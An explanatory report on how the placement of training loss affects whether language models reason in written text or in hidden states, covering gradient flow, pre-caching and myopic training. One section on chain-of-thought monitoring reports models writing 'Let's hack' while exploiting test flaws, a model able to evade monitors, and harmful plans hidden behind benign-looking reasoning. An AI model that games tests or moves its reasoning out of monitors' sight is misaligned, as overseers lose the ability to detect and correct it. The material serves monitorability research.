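# How the placement of training loss affects where in a sequence language models reason

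## What does it mean to put training loss on some positions and not on others?

A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given everything before it. Developers train the model by running it over existing texts, measuring how badly it predicts them (the loss), and adjusting its internal numbers, or weights, to lower that loss. Loss placement is the choice of which positions in a text count toward the loss, and how much. For example, developers can count errors on the answer to a question but not on the question itself, or count errors on the answer but not on the reasoning that leads up to it.

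Loss placement matters most for models that reason. A model can work towards an answer in writing, in its activations while it processes unrelated text, or all at once when it answers, and loss placement influences which of these it learns.

### How a transformer processes a text

The model receives text as tokens, which can be words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks. Nearly all current models are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as the standard architecture for large language models (*Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). This report concerns decoder-only transformers, which process tokens from left to right.

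Each place in the token sequence is a position. At every position, the model turns the token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it up through a fixed number of layers. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state, so each position has a stack of hidden states. Within a layer, an attention step first fetches information from the layer below, at the same position and earlier ones but never later ones. A feedforward step then processes the information gathered at that position. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) call these steps "read" and "compute" in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* The model uses the top hidden state at each position to produce a probability for every token that might come next.

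The model uses the same weights at every position, so it has no separate weights for the seventh token or for answers. Because no position receives information from later ones, a position's stack doesn't change once it has been computed. Software therefore stores the vectors that later positions will need, called keys and values, in a KV cache.

Within a model's hidden states, information can move up through the layers and forward along the text, but never back to an earlier layer. It can return to the bottom layer only through a written token, which the model picks at the top layer and takes as input at the next position. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through the written text at some point.

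### The loss mask

For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and a model with weights $\theta$, the loss at position $t$ is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next:

$$\ell_t(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

The loss at a position is 0 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. During this kind of training, the input contains the true text at every position, regardless of what the model would have predicted, so the model can make all its predictions for a text in one pass.

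A loss mask is a list of zeros and ones, one for each position, that determines which of these losses count:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} m_t\, \ell_t(\theta)}{\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} m_t}$$

Replacing the zeros and ones in the sum with other numbers gives some positions more weight than others. The model predicts each token at the position before it, so "loss on the answer" means loss at the position just before the answer.

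In pretraining, the long first stage of training on bulk text, the mask is normally all ones. In instruction fine-tuning, which teaches a model to respond to requests, developers usually set the mask to zero on the prompt and one on the response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reasons, which are that loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts instead of learning to answer them.

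Computing loss only on the response is a convention, and it has not been proven optimal. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) trained 525 models from five base models and three datasets, with separate loss weights between 0 and 1 for prompt and response. The conventional weighting never gave the best average over their five benchmarks. Equal full weight on prompt and response did so in one of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The best weighting beat the convention by about 6.5% on average, but this somewhat overstates the benefit, because they chose the best of 35 weightings for each combination by its score on those same benchmarks. Six gains above 10% also account for most of that average, while the other nine were under 5%. The weight on the prompt clearly makes a difference, but it is less clear how large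 a difference one could count on in advance.

### Four masks for one sum

For example, the sum 3 + 4 + 5 can be written with one intermediate step as `3 + 4 + 5 = 7 + 5 = 12`. If each number and sign is one token, the question fills positions 1 to 6, including the first equals sign. The reasoning, `7 + 5 =`, fills positions 7 to 10, and the answer is at position 11. The model makes ten predictions, one at each position from 1 to 10.

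| Loss placement | Text | Mask at positions 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss everywhere | `3 + 4 + 5 = 7 + 5 = 12` | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 |
| Loss on the whole response | `3 + 4 + 5 = 7 + 5 = 12` | 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 |
| Loss on the answer only | `3 + 4 + 5 = 7 + 5 = 12` | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 |
| Filler in place of reasoning, loss on the answer | `3 + 4 + 5 = . . . . 12` | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 |

When every position has training loss, some of that loss comes from tokens no model could predict. For example, a model can't tell from `3 + 4 +` that the next number is 5. If all ten digits are equally likely, its expected loss at that position can't fall below about 2.3 nats.

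Developers who train a model on worked solutions commonly apply loss to the whole response. *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (2026), for instance, applies loss to the reasoning and the final answer and uses the prompt only as context. Suppose a half-trained model gives the five response tokens `7`, `+`, `5`, `=` and `12` the probabilities 0.25, 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5. The losses are 1.39, 0.22, 0.69, 0.11 and 0.69, and their mean is 0.62. The answer, `12`, supplies one of the five terms in that mean. If the reasoning were a thousand tokens long, the answer would supply one term in 1,001, and almost all of the training signal would go toward teaching the model to write the reasoning well.

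Under the answer-only mask, the same model has a loss of 0.69, all of it from position 10. This objective doesn't reward the model for predicting `7 + 5 =`. That doesn't hurt its prediction of the answer during training, because the dataset supplies the step. But when the model has to write its own text after the first equals sign, it has had no direct practice in writing the step.

Where a model computes depends as much on the text as on the loss mask. The filler text and the answer-only text have the same mask, but only the answer-only text includes the reasoning. With the reasoning there, the model at position 10 can read a 7 and a 5 and only needs to add them. The dots in the filler text contain no intermediate results, so the model must add all three numbers in its hidden states, either at the dots or just before it answers.

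Researchers also use "answer-only" to describe training on text from which the reasoning has been deleted. *MathShikkha* (2026), a study of small models on mathematics problems in Bangla, compares this with training on reasoning plus answer. It uses the same response-only mask in both conditions, so that the effect of a different mask isn't mistaken for an effect of the reasoning. For the sum above, deletion leaves `3 + 4 + 5 = 12`, and the model must predict the answer at position 6, with no intermediate positions. Masking keeps the four intermediate positions and their tokens, and removes only the loss on predicting those tokens.

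A mask can also exclude only part of a response from the loss. *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following* (2025) trains on both right and wrong responses, but for a wrong response it counts only the loss on a closing tag that marks the response as wrong. With the full response in its context, the model learns to label the error without being trained to write such errors.

### Where the loss falls, what it changes and what people can read

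In the answer-only example, the loss applies only at position 10, but the prediction there uses hidden states that attention reads from positions 1 to 9. Training can therefore lower the loss by making those earlier states more useful. The model also uses the same weights at every position, so an update that helps position 10 changes what the model computes at every other position, both in this text and in all others.

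A zero in the mask therefore only removes that position's next-token prediction from the loss. The model still computes all the hidden states at that position, and later positions can still attend to them. Wu and colleagues observe that transformers prepare information at one position and use it at later ones, and ask whether training optimizes for this directly or whether it is a by-product of predicting the next token well.

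Anyone with access to the text can read the token at each of the eleven positions, scored or unscored. The `7` in the answer-only example, for instance, is legible even though it carries no loss. Nobody can read the hidden states in the same way, but researchers can recover some of their content with probes, which are small models that predict a chosen property from a hidden state. A dot in the filler example is also legible, but it doesn't show what the model computes at that position, which may be nothing or may be the sum of 3 and 4.

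### Reasoning in the text and outside it

A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out as text before its answer. Hidden computation consists of steps towards an answer that the model carries out in its hidden states without writing them down. A filler token is a token without relevant content, such as a dot, that comes before the answer and gives the model extra positions at which to compute.

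Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that models can use filler tokens for computation. They trained small transformers to decide whether a list of number tuples contains three that sum to zero in each digit, modulo 10. On lists of twelve tuples, models that answered immediately reached 66% accuracy, close to chance, while models with a row of dots before the answer reached 100%. The training loss excluded the input but included the dots. Including them probably matters little, because a model soon learns to predict an unvarying row of dots almost perfectly, so the loss there falls close to zero.

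But dots cannot replace written reasoning in general. A written `7` carries a result from the top of one stack to the bottom of the next, where the model can build on it with all its layers. A dot cannot carry a result this way, because it is the same whatever the model has worked out. Filler therefore lets the model do more steps in parallel, but not a longer series of dependent steps, which a long proof needs far more than adding three small numbers does.

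In all these cases the text comes from a dataset, but in reinforcement learning the model writes its own attempts, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. Developers produce reasoning models this way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes these models as able to write a long chain of thought before they respond. Rewards can also be placed at different points, though they affect the tokens in a different way from a mask. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer or result, for example on whether `12` is correct. A process reward is given for individual reasoning steps, for example for `7 + 5` as a sound way to continue.

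### Why it matters where the reasoning happens

The people and programs that oversee a model mostly read its tokens. Korbak and colleagues describe a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and flags anything that looks suspicious or harmful, so that someone can block the response or examine it more closely. Models that exploit a flaw in a test have often written in their reasoning that they were doing so, in phrases as blunt as "Let's hack". *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, such a monitor would probably have caught its agents' activity in the Hugging Face hacking incident if it had been running.

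Monitorability is how well someone reading a model's written reasoning can predict or detect what the model does. One kind of test, used in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), changes something in a model's input, checks whether the model's behaviour shifts, and then checks whether a monitor can tell from the model's output why it shifted. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) instead grades the reasoning itself for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer). Reasoning that consists only of filler scores zero on coverage. Five reasoning models from 2025 scored above 95% on both measures, on hard problems they had solved correctly.

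Those scores describe models under ordinary conditions, and newer models have given more cause for concern. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with more control over its chain of thought and less incriminating information in it. Most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which OpenAI told it to try. Davies and Bearman add that Astra can complete a much wider range of tasks without a chain of thought than earlier models could.

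Loss placement is only one influence on where a model reasons. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, covered reports that Astra runs some of its layers repeatedly, which would allow more sequential steps before each token. OpenAI has not fully confirmed these reports. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, points out that a larger conventional model would also shift computation out of readable text. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models that predict text better also reason better without a chain of thought, and they expect monitoring to become harder as models grow more capable. Korbak and colleagues warn that when a harmful plan is simple enough to fit into hidden states, the written reasoning can look entirely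 benign.

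## How does loss at one position train computation at earlier positions?

In the answer-only version of `3 + 4 + 5 = 7 + 5 = 12`, only the prediction at position 10 contributes to the loss, but training also changes what the model computes at positions 1 to 9. It does this using the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards from the loss through every calculation that led to it. Training then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

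The model uses the same weights $\theta$ at every position, which hides where a change has its effect. Wu and colleagues therefore imagine that each position $i$ has its own copy of the weights, $\theta_i$, and set all the copies equal at the end. When a calculation uses one weight in several places, the effect of changing the weight is the sum of the effects of changing it in each place. With a loss mask $m$ that scores $M$ positions, the gradient is therefore a double sum:

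$$\nabla_\theta L = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} m_j \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}\Big( m_i\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i + \sum_{j>i} m_j\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j \Big)$$

In each term, $i$ is the position whose computation changes and $j$ is the position whose loss causes the change. The second form follows from causality. Position $j$ receives nothing from later positions, so changing the computation at a later position can't affect its loss, and every term with $j < i$ is zero. For three positions, this leaves a triangle:

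| Computation at | Loss at 1 | Loss at 2 | Loss at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | own prediction | future loss | future loss |
| Position 2 | 0 | own prediction | future loss |
| Position 3 | 0 | 0 | own prediction |

The diagonal terms train each position for its own prediction. The terms to the right of the diagonal make up the future-loss gradient, which trains a position for the sake of later predictions. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, call the two groups "prediction" and "state", and point out that both pass through the same hidden states in an ordinary transformer. (They also built a transformer that separates them.)

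A zero in the loss mask removes a column of this table, not a row. If position 2 has no loss, positions 1 and 2 no longer get a gradient from the prediction at position 2, but position 2 still gets one from the loss at position 3.

### The path through keys and values

The only route from one position to another is attention, so the future-loss gradient must travel back through it. Suppose the model gives the correct token too low a probability at position $j$. Backpropagation first goes down the stack at position $j$, from the prediction to the output of an attention step. That output, $o_j$, is a weighted average of the value vectors at position $j$ and earlier ones:

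$$o_j = \sum_{i \le j} \alpha_{ji} v_i$$

The attention weight $\alpha_{ji}$ is the share of its attention that position $j$ gives to position $i$. It depends on how well the query at $j$ matches the key at $i$. The model makes both the key and the value at position $i$ by multiplying the hidden state there, $h_i$, by weight matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$, so a change in $h_i$ can affect $o_j$ in two ways. Liu, Wu and Du (2026), in *AlphaToken*, derive both:

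$$\frac{\partial o_j}{\partial h_i} = \underbrace{\alpha_{ji} W_V}_{\text{through the value}} + \underbrace{\frac{\alpha_{ji}}{\sqrt{d}}\,(v_i - o_j)\otimes(q_j W_K^{\top})}_{\text{through the key}}$$

Here $q_j$ is the query at position $j$ and $d$ is the number of dimensions in the attention head. The first term changes what position $j$ reads from position $i$. The second changes how strongly position $j$ attends to position $i$, which matters only if $v_i$ differs from the average value position $j$ already receives. Liu and colleagues drop the second term in their calculations because it is divided by $\sqrt{d}$, although large queries or key weights could offset that division.

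Both terms contain $\alpha_{ji}$, so a position that receives almost no attention from later positions also receives almost no gradient from them by this route. The gradient that reaches $h_i$ continues down through the layers at position $i$ and changes the weights that produced $h_i$. It can also pass through attention again to even earlier positions. The full future-loss gradient from $j$ to $i$ is the sum over all such paths, including those that run through positions in between.

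Attention in each layer reads hidden states from the layer below, so no later position reads an earlier position's top hidden state, and later losses can't train the last layer through that state. Anything a position computes for later positions to use must be in its hidden state before the last layer.

### A worked example with three positions

This example uses invented numbers and a model far simpler than a real transformer. Each position multiplies its input $x_i$ by a shared weight $w = 0.5$ to get a single-number hidden state, $h_i = w x_i$. The inputs are 1, 2 and 1, so the hidden states are 0.5, 1 and 0.5. Only position 3 has a loss.

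Position 3 gives attention weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the three positions, and the value weight is 2. The score of the correct next token is then

$$z = 2\,(0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.5) = 1.5$$

The only other possible token has a fixed score of 1.5, so the model gives each token a probability of 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. The gradient of the loss with respect to $z$ is the probability of the correct token minus 1, which is −0.5.

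We find the gradient at position 2 by multiplying backwards along the path. The score changes by $2 \times 0.5 = 1$ for each unit of $h_2$, so the gradient with respect to $h_2$ is $-0.5 \times 1 = -0.5$. The hidden state changes by 2 for each unit of $w_2$, the copy of $w$ at position 2, so the gradient for that copy is $-0.5 \times 2 = -1.0$. The same steps give the other two rows. The last column shows the hidden states after one training step with a step size of 0.1, with the attention weights and the value weight held fixed.

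| Position | Mask | Attention from position 3 | Gradient on its copy of $w$ | Hidden state before | Hidden state after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.65 |

The middle position has no loss, but two thirds of the total gradient (−1.5) comes from it. The gradient step increases $w$ from 0.5 to 0.65, which raises the probability of the correct token to 0.61 and lowers the loss to 0.49.

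If the future-loss gradients are zero, only the −0.3 from position 3 remains, and the step raises $w$ to 0.53. The hidden state at position 2 still rises, from 1 to 1.06, because position 2 uses the same weight as position 3.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

The mathematics shows that later losses can shape earlier computation, but not how much of a trained model's computation arises that way. Wu and colleagues set out two rival explanations for why hidden states contain information that later positions use. Under pre-caching, future-loss gradients train the model to compute something at one position that is useless for predicting the next token but useful later. Under breadcrumbs, the features that best predict the next token also happen to help later, so the model leaves useful information behind without being trained to do so.

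In the text "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model could work out "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", but it doesn't need "Austin" to predict "is". If the loss at a later position trained it to do that work early, this would be pre-caching.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give an example in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that looks more like breadcrumbs. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" rather than "a", a model needs some idea that "accountant" is coming. They found features for the coming noun in Qwen-3, a family of open models, and switching these features off made the models worse at choosing "an". The loss on the article alone is enough to reward looking ahead, and the next position can then reuse the result. The ability grew with model size. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter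 model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. In rhyming couplets, though, even the large models seldom planned far ahead.

Finding a future word in a hidden state is therefore weak evidence for pre-caching, and it does not even prove that the model is planning. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could easily predict the future outputs of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, although counting needs no plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise distinguishes between information that a probe can detect and places where an intervention changes what the model later writes.

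Wu and colleagues compared the two explanations by training models with the future-loss gradients blocked. They found evidence mostly for breadcrumbs in small language models, with more pre-caching in larger ones. They also measured gradients over the course of training for the open model Pythia-410M and found that the gradient from a position's own prediction was consistently larger than the gradient from future losses. This suggests that the next token dominates ordinary training, but a model can still learn a good deal from a small gradient that keeps pointing in the same direction.

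### Direct, pre-cached and shared components

Neither hypothesis covers the last step of the worked example, where position 2 changed only because it shares a weight with position 3. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) calls this circuit sharing. A model learns a computation because it helps at one position, and then also performs it at others.

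They separate the three influences with a stop-gradient. This operation leaves a hidden state's value unchanged when the model runs, but makes backpropagation treat it as a constant, so no gradient passes through it. Choose one hidden state, at position $i$ and layer $k$, and write $\ell_j^{\text{sg}}$ for the loss at position $j$ with a stop-gradient on that state. The gradient of $\ell_j$ minus the gradient of $\ell_j^{\text{sg}}$ is then the part that passes through the chosen state. With every position scored and the losses summed, the three components are:

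$$\text{direct} = \nabla_\theta \ell_i - \nabla_\theta \ell_i^{\text{sg}}$$

$$\text{pre-cached} = \sum_{j \neq i}\big(\nabla_\theta \ell_j - \nabla_\theta \ell_j^{\text{sg}}\big)$$

$$\text{shared} = \sum_{j}\nabla_\theta \ell_j^{\text{sg}}$$

The direct component comes from the next-token prediction at position $i$, and the pre-cached component comes from predictions at later positions. Losses at earlier positions don't depend on the chosen state, so they add nothing to the pre-cached component. The shared component is the gradient that reaches the weights without passing through the chosen state.

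The direct, pre-cached and shared components add up to the full gradient, $\sum_j \nabla_\theta \ell_j$, because their stop-gradient terms cancel. For every position $j$, the direct and pre-cached components together contain $-\nabla_\theta \ell_j^{\text{sg}}$ once, and the shared component contains $+\nabla_\theta \ell_j^{\text{sg}}$ once.

In the worked example, with $h_2$ as the chosen state, the direct component is 0 because position 2 has no loss. The pre-cached component is −1.0, and the shared component is −0.2 − 0.3 = −0.5. In a deeper model, these components don't match the double sum term by term. For instance, the direct component for a state at position $i$ also changes the computation at earlier positions that feed into that state.

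### Removing one component at a time

Rofin and colleagues first tested the decomposition on two artificial tasks, using two-layer transformers. In Majority, each sequence has ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, followed by ten tokens drawn from whichever were most frequent in the first part. In Conditioned Majority, the second part contains the tokens that most often followed "A" in the first part.

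No model can predict the random tokens, so for most of the first part, tracking the most frequent token or whether the previous token was "A" doesn't help predict the next token. A model that tracks them anyway must have learned to do so through pre-caching or circuit sharing.

To remove pre-caching, Rofin and colleagues blocked the gradients that travel back through attention to earlier positions. To remove circuit sharing between the two parts, they used one set of weights for the first part and another for the second, while still letting the second part read the keys and values of the first. They then measured accuracy on the first token of the second part, averaged over ten training runs:

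| Training | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Without circuit sharing | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Without pre-caching | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Without either | 0.96 | 0.76 |

Conditioned Majority needs two consecutive attention steps. The first records at each position whether the previous token was "A", and the second collects the tokens that followed an "A". Recording this doesn't help predict random tokens, so only gradients from future losses train the model to do it. Majority needs only one attention step, which can count the tokens at the answer position, so models can learn it without pre-caching.

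Probes on the hidden states in the first part gave similar results. The useless features were hardest to recover in models trained without pre-caching or circuit sharing, and restoring either one made them easier to recover. In Majority, most of the influence on the feature in the first part came from circuit sharing. The model learned to find the most frequent token because the answer depended on it, and then also did so at earlier positions, where the result was not useful.

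### A board state that the next move doesn't need

Othello is a board game in which players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board and flipping their opponent's. OthelloGPT is a transformer trained only on lists of moves. Some researchers found that probes could recover the board state from the model's hidden states, but others reported that this internal board was fragile, especially where different boards allow the same next moves.

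Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer version on random games and divided the occupied squares into useful ones, where flipping the disc would change which moves are legal next, and useless ones, where it wouldn't. Probes recovered the state of useful squares better at every layer, and the gap grew with depth. This fits how gradients flow, since the deepest layers have the least opportunity to affect predictions at later positions.

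To find out where the features came from, they trained the model once, fitted the probes, and then repeated the training run with the same starting weights and data. At each step of the repeat, they measured how far each component moved a feature towards its final form. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the total influence. The units are arbitrary, but a positive number means the component helped build the feature.

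| Component | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct component helped with useful squares but had no detectable effect on useless ones. The model learned the useless squares through the shared and pre-caching components. The shared component seems to have contributed more, with an interval centred on about 6.4, against 1.8 for pre-caching. This makes sense in Othello, where a square that doesn't matter for one move often matters for another, so the model has to be able to track it.

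The evidence comes from a single training run, and Rofin and colleagues computed the influences only for the 16 central squares and every fourth move. The results were also noisy from one position to another. The difference between useful and useless squares is fairly clear, but the exact shares of pre-caching and circuit sharing are uncertain.

### Evidence from language models

Rofin and colleagues trained four-layer models on natural text from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Models trained without pre-caching ended with a loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for ordinary training. This is equivalent to choosing among about 27 equally likely tokens at each position instead of 13.

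Probes recovered parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from both kinds of model, so this large loss in performance did not come from grammar. In ordinary training, the direct component also had much more influence on these features than the pre-cached one. Pre-caching had more influence on only one feature, how far through the original story a token came, and only in the two middle layers. The experiment shows that these small models need pre-caching to predict stories well, but it identifies only one feature that they use it for.

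The method requires repeating the training run, which takes too much compute for a large model. For Gemma 2 2B, a Google model from 2024, Rofin and colleagues instead switched off one feature at a time in the trained model and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They divided the total change at later positions by the change in the immediate next-token prediction. A high ratio suggests that the feature is pre-cached, and a low ratio suggests that it is direct.

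Across 14,565 features, the ratio ranged from 0.002 to more than 13,000. A feature for the word "An" had one of the lowest ratios, and a feature for class and method definitions in code had the highest. Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were more common at both extremes. When Rofin and colleagues strengthened features with high ratios, the model produced more code.

These ratios are less direct evidence than the training experiments because they measure what a feature does in the finished model, not which losses created it. A ratio can also be high because the next token is almost certain regardless of the feature, which may happen often in code.

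Rofin and colleagues also trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from a single hidden state. Features with high ratios contributed less to these predictions than features with low ratios. They take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs, since the information used to predict later tokens seems to come mainly from features that help predict the next one. But pre-caching could still be important for other things. In Conditioned Majority, the pre-cached information that the previous token was "A" is essential to the answer, but it doesn't predict any particular future token.

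### What a loss mask does not control

A mask directly controls only whether a position is trained for its own prediction. If $m_i = 0$, the direct component is zero for every hidden state at position $i$. The pre-cached component remains as long as some later position has a loss and can read from position $i$, and the shared component remains as long as a loss anywhere trains the same weights.

In the answer-only sum, the loss on `12` can therefore train the model to start adding at the plus signs, or at the unscored `7`, if position 10 can use the result. If dots replace the reasoning, the same loss can train the model to compute at the dots. Whether it learns to depends on the task and the model, because a gradient doesn't guarantee that training will find a useful computation.

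Removing a position's own loss may even make hidden computation there easier, because its hidden states no longer have to help predict the next token in that text. When the same hidden states must serve both that prediction and later ones, the two gradients can conflict.

The same distinction matters when developers choose which tokens to train on. Liu and colleagues score each response token by how much it helps training, both through its own loss and through its influence on later losses, and then mask low-scoring tokens. When they ignored the influence on later losses, the average score of a fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B model fell from 56.21 to 54.72.

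The last scored position and all positions after it receive no future-loss gradient, because no later position has a loss. Even there, the model uses weights trained by losses elsewhere, so it can carry out computations it learned at other positions or from other texts.

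## What changes when the gradient from later positions is blocked, separated or increased?

Researchers test how much the future-loss gradient affects a model by changing that gradient and training the model again. Wu and colleagues blocked it in 2024. In July 2026, Monea and colleagues presented a transformer that sends most of it to different positions from the next-token gradient. Multi-token prediction trains each position to predict tokens further ahead as well as the next one, which strengthens the training signal to compute information useful for those later tokens.

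### Myopic training and the myopia gap

Myopic training leaves the forward pass unchanged. Position $j$ still reads the keys and values of every earlier position, but Wu and colleagues compute these from a detached copy of the earlier hidden states, so the gradient from the loss at $j$ doesn't reach those states. Gradient still flows through each position's own key and value.

Wu and colleagues count the weight matrices that produce keys and values as part of the later position's computation, so these matrices still learn from later losses. A myopic model can therefore learn to find and use whatever information earlier positions contain, but later losses don't train those positions to contain it.

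Formally, weights $\tilde\theta$ are myopic if no other weights would predict better at the current position while all earlier positions keep using $\tilde\theta$:

$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} \ell_i(\underbrace{\tilde\theta, \dots, \tilde\theta}_{\text{earlier positions}}, \theta)$$

The myopia gap is the difference between the lowest loss that any myopic weights reach and the lowest loss that any weights reach:

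$$\text{myopia gap} = \min_{\tilde\theta \text{ myopic}} L(\tilde\theta) - \min_{\theta} L(\theta) \ge 0$$

A gap near zero means breadcrumbs are enough. Nobody can compute these minima for a real transformer, so Wu and colleagues estimate the gap by training one model each way and comparing their losses. They also prove that myopic training converges to myopic weights, but the proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which transformers don't have.

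A small gap doesn't rule out a lot of pre-caching. A model trained without gradient from later positions can use all its capacity to predict the next token, which lowers its loss, but its later positions have less useful information to read from earlier ones, which raises it. If both effects were large, they could nearly cancel. Wu and colleagues therefore also measure the local myopia bonus. They train a second model whose positions read their past from a frozen, ordinarily trained model. The second model can use the information the frozen model prepared, but doesn't have to prepare any for later positions itself. Its advantage over the ordinary model measures how much next-token accuracy the ordinary model loses by preparing for later positions.

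### A task that needs pre-caching

Wu and colleagues first tried myopic training on an artificial task. At each position $n$, the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. The correct output is

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

When the switch is off, the model only has to repeat $x_n$. When it is on, the model needs the sum of ten sines, one for each of the ten preceding numbers.

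The two-layer model can solve the task by computing $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$ in the first layer and adding ten such values at a later position in the second. No position needs the sine of its own number for its own output, so circuit sharing can't supply the sine. If the model hasn't computed the sines in advance, it must gather the raw numbers and compute all ten sines at once, which is much harder for a network of this size.

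The table gives the loss after training on 30 million sequences, divided by $p$. A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26.

| Probability that the switch is on | Myopic training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.096 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.016 |
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.0030 |
| 1.0 | 1.26 | 0.0074 |

The myopic models did little or no better than always answering zero. Ordinary models solved the task even at $p = 0.01$, where about 90% of the sines are never needed because the switch stays off at all ten positions that could use them. Probes recovered $\sin(10x_n)$ from the first-layer hidden state at position $n$, but recovered the sines of earlier numbers only from the second layer. This is consistent with the model computing each sine in advance and collecting them later.

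More training would probably not have helped the myopic model, according to a member of Wu's team quoted in *distillation of do language models plan for future tokens* (2024), a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong. The myopic model's loss stayed at its starting value throughout the run, while the ordinary model's loss was flat at zero for most of it. The team member adds that no one can rule out the possibility that myopic training is just slower.

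### Small gaps on ordinary text

Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a 2019 model design with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 4.6 million natural-language passages of 64 tokens each. As a baseline, they trained the same architecture with all keys and values from other positions set to zero, so that each position had access only to its own token.

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
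| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Myopic, reading its past from the ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12, roughly the difference between choosing among 27 equally likely tokens and choosing among 30. Access to earlier positions lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model gets 94% of that benefit without any training to prepare for later positions. The local myopia bonus is only 0.02, so predicting the next token hardly competes with preparing for later ones in a model of this size, and the small gap doesn't come from two large effects that cancel.

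The average doesn't show the trend within each text. The myopic model predicts slightly better than the ordinary one near the beginning, then falls behind as the text gets longer and the ordinary model has more prepared information to use. A test on 64-token passages may therefore understate the gap for longer texts.

Rofin and colleagues found a much larger gap, 0.76, in four-layer models trained on children's stories, which is surprising if pre-caching matters mainly in large models. One possible reason is that they cut the gradient in a different place, after the model has computed the keys and values, so later losses can't train the matrices that produce them. Their myopic models thus lose some of the training to store information in a retrievable form, as well as the training to compute it for later positions. The two gaps aren't directly comparable, because the experiments also used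 different data and Rofin and colleagues trained for only 1,000 steps.

Wu and colleagues also trained eight sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 10 million passages with both ordinary and myopic training. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap in loss grew with model size, and the myopic models also fell further behind on benchmarks. This is the main evidence that larger models do more pre-caching, but it is weaker than the GPT-2 result in one respect. There were too few passages to train the larger models from scratch, so every run started from a finished Pythia model that already pre-cached. Some of that ability may have survived myopic training, which would make the gap too small. Or the larger models may have needed longer to adjust to the new objective, which would make it too large.

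### Multiplication with extra zeros

Wu and colleagues also trained the GPT-2 architecture from scratch to multiply. They wrote numbers with the last digit first and padded them with zeros to a fixed length, so that 62 × 31 = 1922 becomes `2 6 0 0 * 1 3 0 0 = 2 2 9 1 0 0 0 0`. They counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

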